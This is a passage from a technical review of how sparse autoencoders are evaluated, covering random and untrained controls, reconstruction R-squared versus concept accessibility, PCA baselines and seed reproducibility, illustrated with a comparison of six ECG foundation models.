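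Some scores separate trained from untrained SAEs more clearly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two collections of photographs in which people had labelled attributes, such as a bird's striped belly, or objects. They treated each feature as on or off and compared it with each label using the F₁ score, which is high only if the feature is active on most images with that label and few others. When they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, the matching score dropped clearly on both collections. Several established scores failed the same check, and one, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours after passing through the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

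Untrained SAEs also matched the labels better as they grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score at each width:

$$\Delta\text{MatchScore} = \text{MatchScore}_{\text{trained}} - \text{MatchScore}_{\text{untrained}}$$

This is the same idea as the margin over random in the ECG study. It works well for its purpose of comparing dictionaries of different sizes on a single model, where the subtraction can't hide differences between models.

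They also address concepts that one feature can't capture. A striped belly, for example, might need one feature for stripes and one for bellies. Their procedure picks the feature that best matches a label, removes the images it accounts for, and looks for the feature that best matches the rest. It stops after three features or when adding another doesn't help. These groups matched the labels better than single features for every SAE design, but did much worse than a linear probe. For the ECG models, the steep rise from one SAE feature to four suggests that the same approach would recover more of the concepts while leaving a person only a few features to inspect.

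### What if the model itself has learned nothing?

A random dictionary tests the SAE but leaves the foundation model unchanged. A stricter control also randomises the model's weights to test whether the features reflect anything the model learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of normal and randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored 100 features from each SAE for automated interpretability, and in many settings the normal and randomised models had similar scores. When they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's usual input vector, the scores dropped to near chance, so the test does not give high scores in every case.

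They argue that text is already sparse and structured, and that a random network passes on much of this structure. An SAE can then find a feature that is easy to describe, such as one for a particular word, but does not come from training. Heap and colleagues found support for this with a different measure, how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens (words or pieces of words). In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in randomised models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

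Heap and colleagues, however, cite two earlier studies in which SAE scores did separate trained from random models, one using one-layer language models and the other using chess models. In their own experiments, the gap was wider for small models than for large ones. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia-1B with more of their metrics. Automated interpretability scores were again close for the trained and random models, but SAEs on the trained model did significantly better at tasks with labelled concepts, including single-feature probing. SAEs on the random model did about as well as its raw activations or worse. Accessibility also depends on labelled concepts, so these results are a reason to trust it more than automated descriptions.

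However, Karvonen and colleagues also report that linear probes applied directly to the activations, without an SAE, reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. Most of what a probe could read was therefore available without the model learning anything, which should worry anyone who relies on labelled concepts alone.

The same could easily be true of ECGs. The amplitude of the R wave is almost directly visible in the signal, and a random network that mixes the samples would probably preserve it. Concepts that depend on timing, such as the PR interval, should be harder for a random network to expose. Duan and Qiu report no untrained-model control, so nobody knows how much of ECG-JEPA's 0.342 comes from its pretraining and how much from its architecture and the ECGs themselves. Running this control on all six encoders at the middle depth, with *E* = 8 and three seeds,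 would mean training 18 SAEs. The native coordinates and ridge probes need no SAEs, so one could check those first. If a randomised ECG-JEPA still led the other randomised models, the pretrained model's first place would have more to do with how it divides and averages the signal than with what it learned from 174,000 ECGs.

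## Measuring reconstruction, and why it can disagree with accessibility

Unlike accessibility and coverage, reconstruction fidelity (*R*²) scores the whole dictionary and is close to what an SAE's training optimises. Even near-perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that a model's features track clinical concepts well. Of the six ECG models, the one with the best reconstruction ranks fifth on accessibility.

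### What *R*² averages

*R*² is 1 − SSE/SST, where SSE is the total squared reconstruction error and SST is the activations' total squared distance from their mean. An SAE that returned the mean for every ECG would score 0.

Computing SST without subtracting the mean can greatly inflate the score. Suppose the mean activation has a squared length of 100 and the activations vary around it with a total variance of 1. Without the subtraction, an SAE that returned the mean activation for every patient would score 1 − 1/101 ≈ 0.99.

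*R*² is also a weighted average over coordinates, in which each coordinate counts in proportion to its variance:

$$R^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j R_j^2, \qquad w_j = \frac{\text{Var}(x_j)}{\sum_i \text{Var}(x_i)}$$

If one of 768 coordinates has 90% of the total variance, an SAE can score 0.90 by copying that coordinate and returning the mean for the other 767. Standardising the coordinates first (dividing each by its standard deviation) gives each a weight of 1/768, and the same SAE then scores 0.001.

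Real models can come close to the first situation. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) describes SAEs trained without any normalisation on an image-generating model. The SAEs reconstructed its activations adequately with fewer than 1,000 live features, and a few coordinates contained most of the variance.

Duan and Qiu train their SAEs on standardised activations. Assuming that they standardised each coordinate separately and measured *R*² on the standardised values, one coordinate with a very large variance can't dominate their scores. Their scores also aren't comparable with those from studies that don't standardise. For example, an SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reached 0.9978 on activations that still had their original variances, which doesn't show that its reconstruction is better than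 HuBERT-ECG's at 0.985.

Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, but the variance can still differ between directions. If every pair of the 768 coordinates has a correlation of 0.9, the coordinates mostly rise and fall together, and a single direction has 90% of the variance.

### Two invented models

Suppose that model A's activations vary in two directions. One is a nuisance, such as the noise level of the recording, with a variance of 100. The other is a clinical concept with a variance of 1, unrelated to the nuisance. Model B's activations vary in ten directions with equal variance, and one of them is the concept. Each SAE drops one direction:

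| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the SAE keeps | The nuisance | Nine directions, including the concept |
| Variance kept | 100 of 101 | 9 of 10 |
| *R*² | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Accessibility of the concept | 0 | 1 |

(The last row assumes that a feature tracks its direction perfectly, which ignores the losses from one-sided, sparse features.)

A ranking by *R*² puts A first, although its SAE has dropped the only concept a cardiologist wanted from it. Training worked as intended. If A's SAE can keep only one direction, dropping the nuisance adds 100 units of error and dropping the concept adds 1, so the training objective favors keeping the nuisance.

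Whether standardising helps depends on how the nuisance and concept directions align with A's coordinates. If they are A's two coordinates, each has a variance of 1 after standardising, and an SAE that keeps only one of them has an *R*² of 0.50. But if the two directions lie at 45 degrees to the coordinates, each coordinate mixes them equally. Both coordinates then have a variance of 50.5, so standardising divides them by the same number and *R*² stays at 0.99.

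### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

An alternative is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse the output gets. This measures an error by its effect on the output rather than by its size.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, report both kinds of score. Their model reads light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice, and summarises each event in 256 numbers. A final stage, called a head, turns these numbers into an estimate of the direction the neutrino came from. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features and an active budget of 16 on the standardised summaries, then gave the head the reconstructions instead of the originals. The predicted direction moved by 0.65° on average. When they replaced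 every summary with the mean, which removes all information about the event, it moved by 56°. The share of the head's behaviour that the SAE preserves is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.65}{56} \approx 0.99$$

This SAE's *R*² is also 0.99, so the two scores agree here. The deviation in degrees is easier to judge than either score because it can be compared with the head's own error. The head's predictions miss the true direction by 59° on average, so an extra 0.65° is negligible.

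The scores don't always agree. He and colleagues inserted reconstructions into Qwen3 language models and measured how much of their original performance the models kept. Raising the number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the models' performance. The extra features evidently restored small parts of the activation that the later layers needed. In model A, this test would detect the missing concept if the model's output depended on it.

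But the result depends on which output the researcher measures. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a feature that is active for bright, clean events. Setting it to zero changed the direction head's error by only 0.03°, no more than removing an unrelated feature did. A second head, trained on the same summaries to predict the first head's error, relied heavily on the feature, and its predicted error rose by roughly a third when the feature was set to zero. An SAE that lost this feature would therefore have looked poor when judged by the second head, even though it looked almost perfect by the first.

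This is awkward when comparing ECG models because they were pretrained on different tasks and so have no output in common. A researcher could train the same simple classifier for each model, for instance to recognise left bundle branch block from the last layer, and compare its accuracy on original and reconstructed activations. Duan and Qiu don't report such a test, so *R*² is their only measure of reconstruction.

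High scores of both kinds still don't guarantee accessible concepts. In the neutrino study, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also used ridge regression to predict properties of each event's shape. The table gives the share of each property's variance that they could predict on new events:

| Property | All 256 coordinates | All 1,024 features | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
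| Vertical extent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Concentration of the light | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

Unlike A's SAE, this one kept nearly all the information about three of the four properties, but it spread that information over many features. For straightness, it took 128 features to reach 90% of the full dictionary's score. So *R*² and accessibility can disagree either because the SAE discards a concept or because it splits the concept across many features. Comparing the last two columns shows which has happened.

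### The missing control: activations with few dimensions

A high *R*² can mean that the activations vary along few directions. If a model's 768 coordinates effectively contained only 96 independent quantities, 96 numbers per ECG would be enough to reconstruct all 768 coordinates, whether or not any of those 96 numbers were meaningful.

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures this directly. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of what remains, and so on. It doesn't involve sparsity or concepts. If the variances along these directions are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_*d*, the first *k* components together explain

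$$R^2_{\text{PCA}}(k) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

The natural control for an SAE with an active budget of 96 is PCA with 96 components, fitted on the training patients and scored on the test patients. Both describe an ECG with 96 numbers (on average, for the SAE), but PCA uses the same 96 directions for every ECG, while the SAE chooses from its whole dictionary each time. If the first 96 principal components explained 0.98 of the variance in HuBERT-ECG's activations, the SAE's *R*² of 0.985 would be weak evidence that those activations consist of sparse features.

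Duan and Qiu report no PCA comparison. Adding one would take 30 PCA fits, one for each model and depth, and no SAE training. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also matches the number of PCA components to the number of active features, but does so to limit what fine-tuning can change rather than to check reconstruction.

A second version of PCA also selects components separately for each ECG, by computing all 768 coefficients and keeping the 96 largest in absolute value. Some of its score comes from this selection alone. If the activations were unstructured, with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction, the first 96 components would explain 12.5% of the variance, but the 96 largest coefficients would explain 50%. Scores above 0.90 therefore show that the ECG activations have structure, but not whether that structure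 consists of sparse features or just a small number of dimensions.

Some studies outside medicine include this control. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs on two models that describe places on Earth, AlphaEarth and Tessera. With 16 active features or components, the shares of variance explained were:

| | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.70 | 0.52 |
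| SAE with random, frozen directions | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Trained SAE | 0.973 | 0.916 |

The trained SAEs learned something PCA can't express. But AlphaEarth was ahead before any SAE training, so its lead of 0.06 in the last row doesn't necessarily mean it has more or better sparse features.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the same comparison for nine language models. It leaves out the first principal component, which can swamp everything else, and gives each method 64 coefficients for the rest. Four of the models show the range:

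| Model | PCA, first 64 | PCA, largest 64 per token | Trained SAE | Share of the first column's error that the SAE removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 65% |
| GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 47% |

Of the nine models, Pythia-70M has the best SAE reconstruction and the smallest gain over ordinary PCA (0.22). Pythia-6.9B has the second-worst reconstruction and the largest gain (0.46). Ranking the models by gain instead of reconstruction would nearly reverse their order.

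That isn't quite fair to Pythia-70M, though, because PCA left only 0.34 of its variance to explain. The last column corrects for this, and by that measure the two Pythia models are almost level. Most of the gap in their *R*² was there before anyone trained an SAE. (Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates and Pythia-6.9B has 4,096, so 64 components also cover much more of the smaller model. The ECG comparison avoids this problem because *d* = 768 throughout.)

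Some indirect evidence already suggests that low dimensionality explains the ECG models' reconstruction ranking. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, ranking the six models from highest to lowest *R*² gives the same order as ranking them from most to fewest dead features, a match with a 1 in 720 probability by chance. The five relative depths follow the same pattern.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a mechanism. When a few principal components carry most of the variance, the features that happen to align with them have the largest values on every input. These features take up nearly all of the active budget, and the others die. In the paper's worst case, the DNA model Evo1, 96% of the features were dead. Concentrated variance would also make activations easy to reconstruct, so it would produce both columns of the ECG results. The pattern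 could have another cause, but PCA would show whether concentrated variance is responsible.

Comparing each SAE with PCA wouldn't settle which model is more interpretable. In the invented example, PCA scores 0.99 on model A with one component and 0.90 on model B with nine, so neither SAE beats PCA. This control shows that neither *R*² counts in its dictionary's favor, but only the concept correlations show that B's dictionary is the useful one. Having few dimensions isn't a defect, either. Someone who only needs an accurate copy of the activations can rely on a high *R*² as it stands.

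### How the six ECG models rank

The table gives Duan and Qiu's scores, averaged over widths, depths and seeds, with each model's rank in brackets. The table does not show the uncertainty in these averages.

| Model | *R*², PTB-XL | Accessibility, PTB-XL | Coverage, PTB-XL | *R*², MIMIC | Accessibility, MIMIC | Coverage, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 (5) | 0.331 (3) | 0.806 (1) | 0.958 (5) | 0.295 (2) | 0.674 (2) |
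| CSFM | 0.964 (3) | 0.266 (6) | 0.659 (6) | 0.979 (3) | 0.261 (6) | 0.582 (6) |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 (4) | 0.331 (2) | 0.788 (2) | 0.955 (6) | 0.282 (3) | 0.625 (3) |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 (2) | 0.351 (1) | 0.772 (3) | 0.985 (2) | 0.324 (1) | 0.781 (1) |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 (1) | 0.272 (5) | 0.663 (5) | 0.990 (1) | 0.279 (4) | 0.610 (4) |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 (6) | 0.314 (4) | 0.726 (4) | 0.960 (4) | 0.274 (5) | 0.600 (5) |

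HuBERT-ECG has the best reconstruction on PTB-XL. Its SAEs leave 1.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.4% for ST-MEM, but ST-MEM does better on both concept scores. Across all 15 pairs of models, *R*² and accessibility rank the two models the same way in eight pairs and opposite ways in seven, for a Kendall's τ of 1/15 ≈ 0.07. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, they rank them the same way in seven and opposite ways in eight, so τ is −0.07. Among these models, reconstruction predicts which of two is more accessible about as well as chance. Six models are too few to say whether that holds for ECG models in general.

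A model can also score well on both reconstruction and accessibility. ECG-JEPA ranks second on reconstruction and first on accessibility on both databases. A possible explanation is that HuBERT-ECG and ECG-JEPA both concentrate their variance in few directions, but ECG-JEPA's directions are more closely related to the clinical measurements. Consistent with this, even the arbitrary directions in the random dictionaries tracked the concepts unusually well in ECG-JEPA. HuBERT-ECG also scores low when a ridge regression uses all its native coordinates, so its SAEs aren't obscuring a large amount of clinical information.

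On PTB-XL, ECG-JEPA leads on accessibility and CARDIAC-FM leads on coverage, although both measures come from the same 49 correlations. Suppose one model tracks three concepts with correlations of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.15, and another tracks all three at 0.30. The first has the higher mean, 0.45 against 0.30, but covers only two of the three concepts at the 0.20 threshold. ECG-JEPA resembles the first model. Its median correlation is 0.406, well above its mean of 0.351, and a quarter of its concepts are below 0.250. CARDIAC-FM has a lower mean but covers more concepts, though its lead is small, at 0.806 (39.5 concepts) against 0.772 (37.8 concepts).

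### What recurs on the second database

HuBERT-ECG leads in reconstruction on both databases, and ECG-JEPA leads in accessibility on both. The top three models in reconstruction also keep their order, but the bottom three reverse theirs, from ECG-FM, CARDIAC-FM, ST-MEM on PTB-XL to ST-MEM, CARDIAC-FM, ECG-FM on MIMIC-IV-ECG. Those three are only 0.005 apart on MIMIC-IV-ECG, so their order there means little. But ST-MEM was also last on PTB-XL by 0.020, which seemed a reliable gap, and it did not stay last on MIMIC-IV-ECG. Prior exposure to the data doesn't explain the reversal, because ECG-FM was pretrained on MIMIC-IV-ECG and ST-MEM was not.

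In the replication, the coverage leader changes from CARDIAC-FM to ECG-JEPA. The replication confirms, as Duan and Qiu say, that reconstruction and accessibility have different leaders. But for coverage, it changed both the patients and the concept list, which shrank from 49 concepts to seven. The shorter list may favor ECG-JEPA because it includes heart rate and QRS duration, both of which ECG-JEPA tracks unusually well on PTB-XL.

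The shorter list might also explain why accessibility and coverage rank the models in the same order on MIMIC-IV-ECG. Recomputing the PTB-XL scores with only the seven matching concepts would show how much of the change comes from the list. This needs no new training because the SAEs and their correlations already exist. If ECG-JEPA then led in coverage on PTB-XL as well, CARDIAC-FM's first place there would depend on the other 42 concepts, not on the patients.

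### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Since a real model's true directions are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features:

1. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions.
2. For each activation they switched on about 20 of these features, gave each a random strength, and added them up.
3. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features and a budget of 20, so that both settings matched the truth.
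4. They looked up the most similar decoder direction for every true feature, and treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features are common and most are rare. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. This is partly because, by a rough calculation, the most common 8% of the features account for 55% of all the activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by learning those and approximating the rest.

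Rarity can't be the only reason. In a simpler version where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three of the 3,200 features. TopK matched 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. This matters for the ECG study because Duan and Qiu use BatchTopK.

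The numbers don't transfer to ECGs, though. The artificial setup crowds 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, its *R*² of 0.71 is far below the ECG scores, and its features occur independently, whereas a fast heart rate and a short RR interval occur together. TopK's advantage may not transfer either. On a real language model, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts came close to fully trained ones, just as the other designs did.

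Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs, with budgets of 20 and 100, on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features do occur together. They present the results as confirmation that *R*² misleads. For example, BatchTopK with a budget of 100 explained 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its best match was only 0.49. But the results also partly support *R*², because in 27 of the 28 possible pairs of these eight SAEs, the SAE with the higher *R*² also had the higher similarity. On real activations, *R*² separated trained SAEs from the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, more reliably than the probing or editing scores did.

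So *R*² seems to be a good guide for choosing between SAEs trained on the same activations, even though its value is a poor measure of how many features are right. A comparison of foundation models can't rely on it this way, because each model has different activations. HuBERT-ECG's higher *R*² may come from better features or from easier activations, and the synthetic tests can't distinguish the two because they always hold the activations fixed.

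### Combine, filter or report separately?

Combining *R*² and accessibility into a single overall score requires someone to choose their weights. Suppose a researcher rescales both measures on PTB-XL so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 on each, then takes a weighted average. ECG-JEPA comes first unless *R*² gets more than 83% of the weight. Second place is much more sensitive to the weights. ECG-FM is second with equal weights, but HuBERT-ECG is second once *R*² gets 52%, and no fact about ECGs or SAEs could decide between those two weightings.

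Comparing the scores separately settles most of the choice between models without any weights. On both databases, ECG-JEPA beats CSFM, ECG-FM, CARDIAC-FM and ST-MEM on both *R*² and accessibility, and only HuBERT-ECG beats it on *R*². A reader who cares only about these two scores can therefore choose between ECG-JEPA and HuBERT-ECG. A reader who also cares about coverage on PTB-XL would also have reason to consider CARDIAC-FM and ECG-FM.

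Another possibility is a minimum standard, such as Duan and Qiu's fidelity gate (an *R*² of at least 0.90 and fewer than 20% dead features). Such a gate makes sense because, if an SAE misses half of the variance and no feature tracks the PR interval, the model may well represent the interval in the missing half.

This gate excludes the wrong SAEs. In the invented example, A's SAE passes easily without the concept, while B's would fail if it kept the concept but dropped one more direction. For the real models, nearly all the filtering comes from the rule on dead features. The lowest average *R*² on MIMIC-IV-ECG is 0.955, so all six models meet the *R*² requirement on average, but only ECG-FM and CARDIAC-FM have an average share of dead features below 20%. Applying the gate to these averages would exclude the three models with the best reconstruction, including ECG-JEPA, which has the highest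 accessibility.

Removing only the SAEs that fail would break up the matched blocks. If HuBERT-ECG's widest dictionaries failed and ECG-FM's passed, the two averages would cover different widths. Duan and Qiu sensibly keep failed SAEs in their averages. They list the pass rate among their measures but don't report it for the six models. Publishing the pass rates would let readers check whether the models rank in the same order in the blocks where all six SAEs pass.

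A separate check for each concept would work better. Before concluding that a concept has no good feature, the researcher compares a ridge regression on all SAE features with one on the original activation. If the regression on SAE features does much worse, the SAE may have lost the concept, and the concept's low accessibility is weak evidence about the model. The averages at *E* = 8 suggest that *R*² is a poor substitute for this check. CSFM ranks third in reconstruction, but its SAE features retain only 82% of the full activation's correlation with the concepts, the lowest share of the six models. CARDIAC-FM ranks fifth in reconstruction and retains 89%.

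## Measuring reproducibility across training seeds

The SAE scores in the previous sections are averages over training seeds, and these averages can stay similar even when the features differ from run to run. When Duan and Qiu retrained their SAEs at *E* = 8, the scores changed only slightly, but the individual directions agreed much less between runs.

### Why two good dictionaries can differ

Differences in feature order between runs are harmless. The same feature may be number 12 in one SAE and number 4,031 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that two SAEs can contain exactly the same features while their weights look very different. A comparison therefore has to match the features first.

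Other differences remain after matching, because the training objective can have many equally good solutions. Suppose a model represents the angle of the heart's electrical axis as a point on a circle in some plane, all angles are equally common, and an SAE has three features for the angle, one of which is active at a time. One run might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. The data look the same after any rotation of the circle, so both runs have the same reconstruction error. But each feature's nearest counterpart in the other run is 60° away, a cosine similarity of 0.5. More data would not make the runs agree, since neither solution is better.

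The two sets of features span the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind, with each run learning different directions within a shared subspace.

Training can also stop before it reaches a good solution, or reach one that is only locally optimal. The runs then disagree for reasons that have little to do with the model.

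### Matching features one by one

The simplest measure takes each feature in SAE A and finds the most similar decoder direction in SAE B:

$$m_i = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{w}_i^A, \mathbf{w}_j^B)$$

The average of *m*ᵢ over all features is the mean maximum cosine. Two features in A can share the same counterpart in B, so the average can look high even if B lacks something that A has. Suppose that each SAE has three features with these cosines:

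| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and A3 is matched to B3, which gives a mean of (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60)/3 = 0.78. B2 has no match.

One-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner. With three features there are six possible assignments:

| Partners of A1, A2, A3 | Total cosine |
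|---|---|
| B1, B2, B3 | 1.80 |
| B1, B3, B2 | 1.30 |
| B2, B1, B3 | 2.25 |
| B2, B3, B1 | 1.10 |
| B3, B1, B2 | 1.15 |
| B3, B2, B1 | 0.50 |

The third assignment is best, with a mean of 0.75. Always taking the largest remaining cosine would have paired A1 with B1 and given a total of 1.80, because it would have left A2 with B2, a weaker match. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without listing them all, since 256 features have too many possible assignments to check.

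With large dictionaries, the choice between the two methods may matter little. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the maximum with Hungarian matching, the sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

The percentage of features shared across seeds depends heavily on how a match is defined, so it means very little without the matching rule. A common rule counts a feature as matched if its cosine similarity with a feature from another seed reaches 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also use a stricter rule based on Paulo and Belrose's method. They match encoder and decoder directions separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. For one type of SAE trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features passed the first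 rule and 1.7% passed the second.

Jedryszek and Crook also ignore the sign of the cosine, while Duan and Qiu keep it. Keeping it seems better for SAEs, because feature values can't be negative, so a direction and its opposite respond to different inputs.

### Counting reappearances, and comparing subspaces

With many seeds, a researcher can estimate how likely each individual feature is to return. Gerasimov and colleagues take one SAE as the anchor, train *n* others, and count how many of them contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to feature *i*:

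$$\hat p_i = \frac{\#\{\text{other SAEs with } m_i \ge 0.7\}}{n}$$

Under one definition, a feature is stable if its probability of reappearing in an SAE trained with a different seed is at least 0.95, and unstable if that probability is at most 0.05. Three seeds aren't enough to classify individual features this way. Each feature can be checked against only two other SAEs, so its estimated probability can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A feature with a true probability of 0.5 would reappear in both a quarter of the time and be misclassified as stable. Three seeds can still give a usable average over hundreds of features.

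Subspace overlap drops the requirement that individual features match. It measures whether two sets of directions span the same region:

1. Choose *r* features from each SAE.
2. Replace each set of directions with *r* perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, and put them in the columns of *Q*_A and *Q*_B.
3. Compute

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\,\|Q_A^{\top}Q_B\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

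The θᵢ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the electrical-axis example the overlap is 1, although no feature has a close match.

The measure works only for a subset of the dictionary. Any 768 independent directions span all 768 dimensions, so two whole dictionaries would usually have an overlap of 1 even if their directions were random.

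### What chance alone produces

The earlier formula for chance correlations also works for directions, with dimensions in place of recordings. The largest cosine between one random direction and *N* others in *d* dimensions is roughly

$$m_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

| Number of candidate directions | Dimensions | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 768 | 0.12 |
| 768 | 768 | 0.13 |
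| 24,576 | 768 | 0.16 |
| 512 | 128 | 0.31 |

At these sizes, the true average is about 10% to 15% lower than the formula's value, and one-to-one matching lowers it a little further. For two random sets of 256 directions in 768 dimensions, the matched cosine is about 0.10. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives a more exact chance level from the order statistics of random cosines, and it agrees with simulated dictionaries to within 0.03%.

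The last row of the table shows why the number of dimensions matters. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs with 512 features on 128-dimensional activations from small networks that solve physics equations. The mean matched cosine between seeds was 0.33 to 0.37, depending on the equation, and only 1% to 2% of features exceeded 0.7. The paper describes the dictionaries as different but equally valid decompositions, which is possible, but random directions would have had nearly as high a mean cosine. Each SAE also trained for only about 1,200 steps (600 passes over 16,000 points in batches of 8,192), so the features may still have been changing when training ended.

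If overlap is measured as the mean squared cosine, two random *r*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space have a chance overlap of *r*/*d*, which is 1/3 for *r* = 256 and *d* = 768. For the same dimensions, the chance level is about 0.51 if a study averages the cosines without squaring them, and 0.58 if it takes the square root of the overlap.

Both formulas assume that random directions spread evenly over all *d* dimensions, but training pushes decoder directions towards the directions in which the activations vary most. If the activations vary mainly in 100 dimensions, the chance cosine for 256 candidates rises from 0.12 to 0.33. Drawing random directions with the same covariance as the activations would give a better baseline and take almost no compute.

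### The six ECG models

Duan and Qiu keep up to 256 live features from each SAE, choosing those that are active most often on the validation set. They match these across each pair of seeds with the Hungarian algorithm, then compute the overlap of the subspaces that they span. The scores below are for MIMIC-IV-ECG, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Matched cosine | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|
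| CARDIAC-FM | 0.366 (2) | 0.718 (5) |
| CSFM | 0.293 (6) | 0.778 (1) |
| ECG-FM | 0.378 (1) | 0.702 (6) |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.340 (4) | 0.748 (4) |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.323 (5) | 0.762 (2) |
| ST-MEM | 0.348 (3) | 0.760 (3) |

The matched cosines are three to four times the chance level of 0.10 but still low. A cosine of 0.34 is an angle of 70 degrees. The mean could be 0.34 because 27% of a model's features recurred exactly and the rest matched only by chance (0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.10 ≈ 0.34), or because every feature had a mediocre match. A cardiologist could rely on about a quarter of the features in the first case and none in the second. Reporting the share of features with a cosine above 0.7 would distinguish these cases, and it can be computed from the existing matched pairs.

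Duan and Qiu compare their matched cosines with a floor from 100 random pairings. That floor is somewhat too low, because random pairs of evenly spread directions have an average cosine near 0, but the best matching of two random sets reaches 0.10. They should have used the Hungarian algorithm to match random sets too.

The subspace overlaps look much better, and Duan and Qiu conclude that the selected subspace is the more stable unit for interpretation across seeds. They don't give a formula for their "normalized overlap", but every model exceeds chance even under the least favorable definition above, which puts chance at 0.58. However, that chance level assumes evenly spread directions, which is generous here. If a model's activations varied mainly in 300 dimensions, two sets of 256 directions chosen at random within those dimensions would overlap by 0.85.

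We can check the two scores against each other. Suppose the directions from both seeds were random within one shared region of *D* dimensions. Their overlap would be 256/*D*, so an overlap of 0.74 implies a region of about 346 dimensions. The formula gives a matched cosine of about 0.18 for random directions in that region, well below the observed values of 0.29 to 0.38. The seeds therefore seem to share some individual features as well as a region, unless the variance within the region is very uneven.

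Matched cosine and subspace overlap rank the models in the table in almost exactly opposite orders. In 14 of the 15 pairs of models, the one with the higher matched cosine has the lower subspace overlap (τ = −0.87). Two random orders would be this close to a complete reversal less than 1% of the time. On PTB-XL, ECG-FM again has the highest matched cosine (0.371) and CSFM the highest subspace overlap (0.757), so the two measures have different leaders on more than one database.

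Duan and Qiu treat the two measures as complementary, but the near-perfect reversal between them suggests a common cause, plausibly concentrated variance. If a model's activations vary along few directions, every SAE has to cover the same small region, which raises the overlap. But SAEs can divide that region in many ways, which lowers the matched cosine. The three models with the highest *R*² on this database, HuBERT-ECG, ECG-JEPA and CSFM, also have the three lowest matched cosines, which fits this explanation. The PCA comparison proposed for *R*² would test it.

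If that is right, neither column measures how reproducible a model's concepts are. A reader shouldn't choose CSFM for its stable subspaces or ECG-FM for its stable features without knowing how the variance is spread.

### What the 256 most active features hide

Keeping 256 features at every width has the advantage of holding the chance levels constant as the dictionary grows. But 256 features are a third of the smallest dictionary and 1% of the largest, so at *E* = 32 the score leaves out the other 99% of features.

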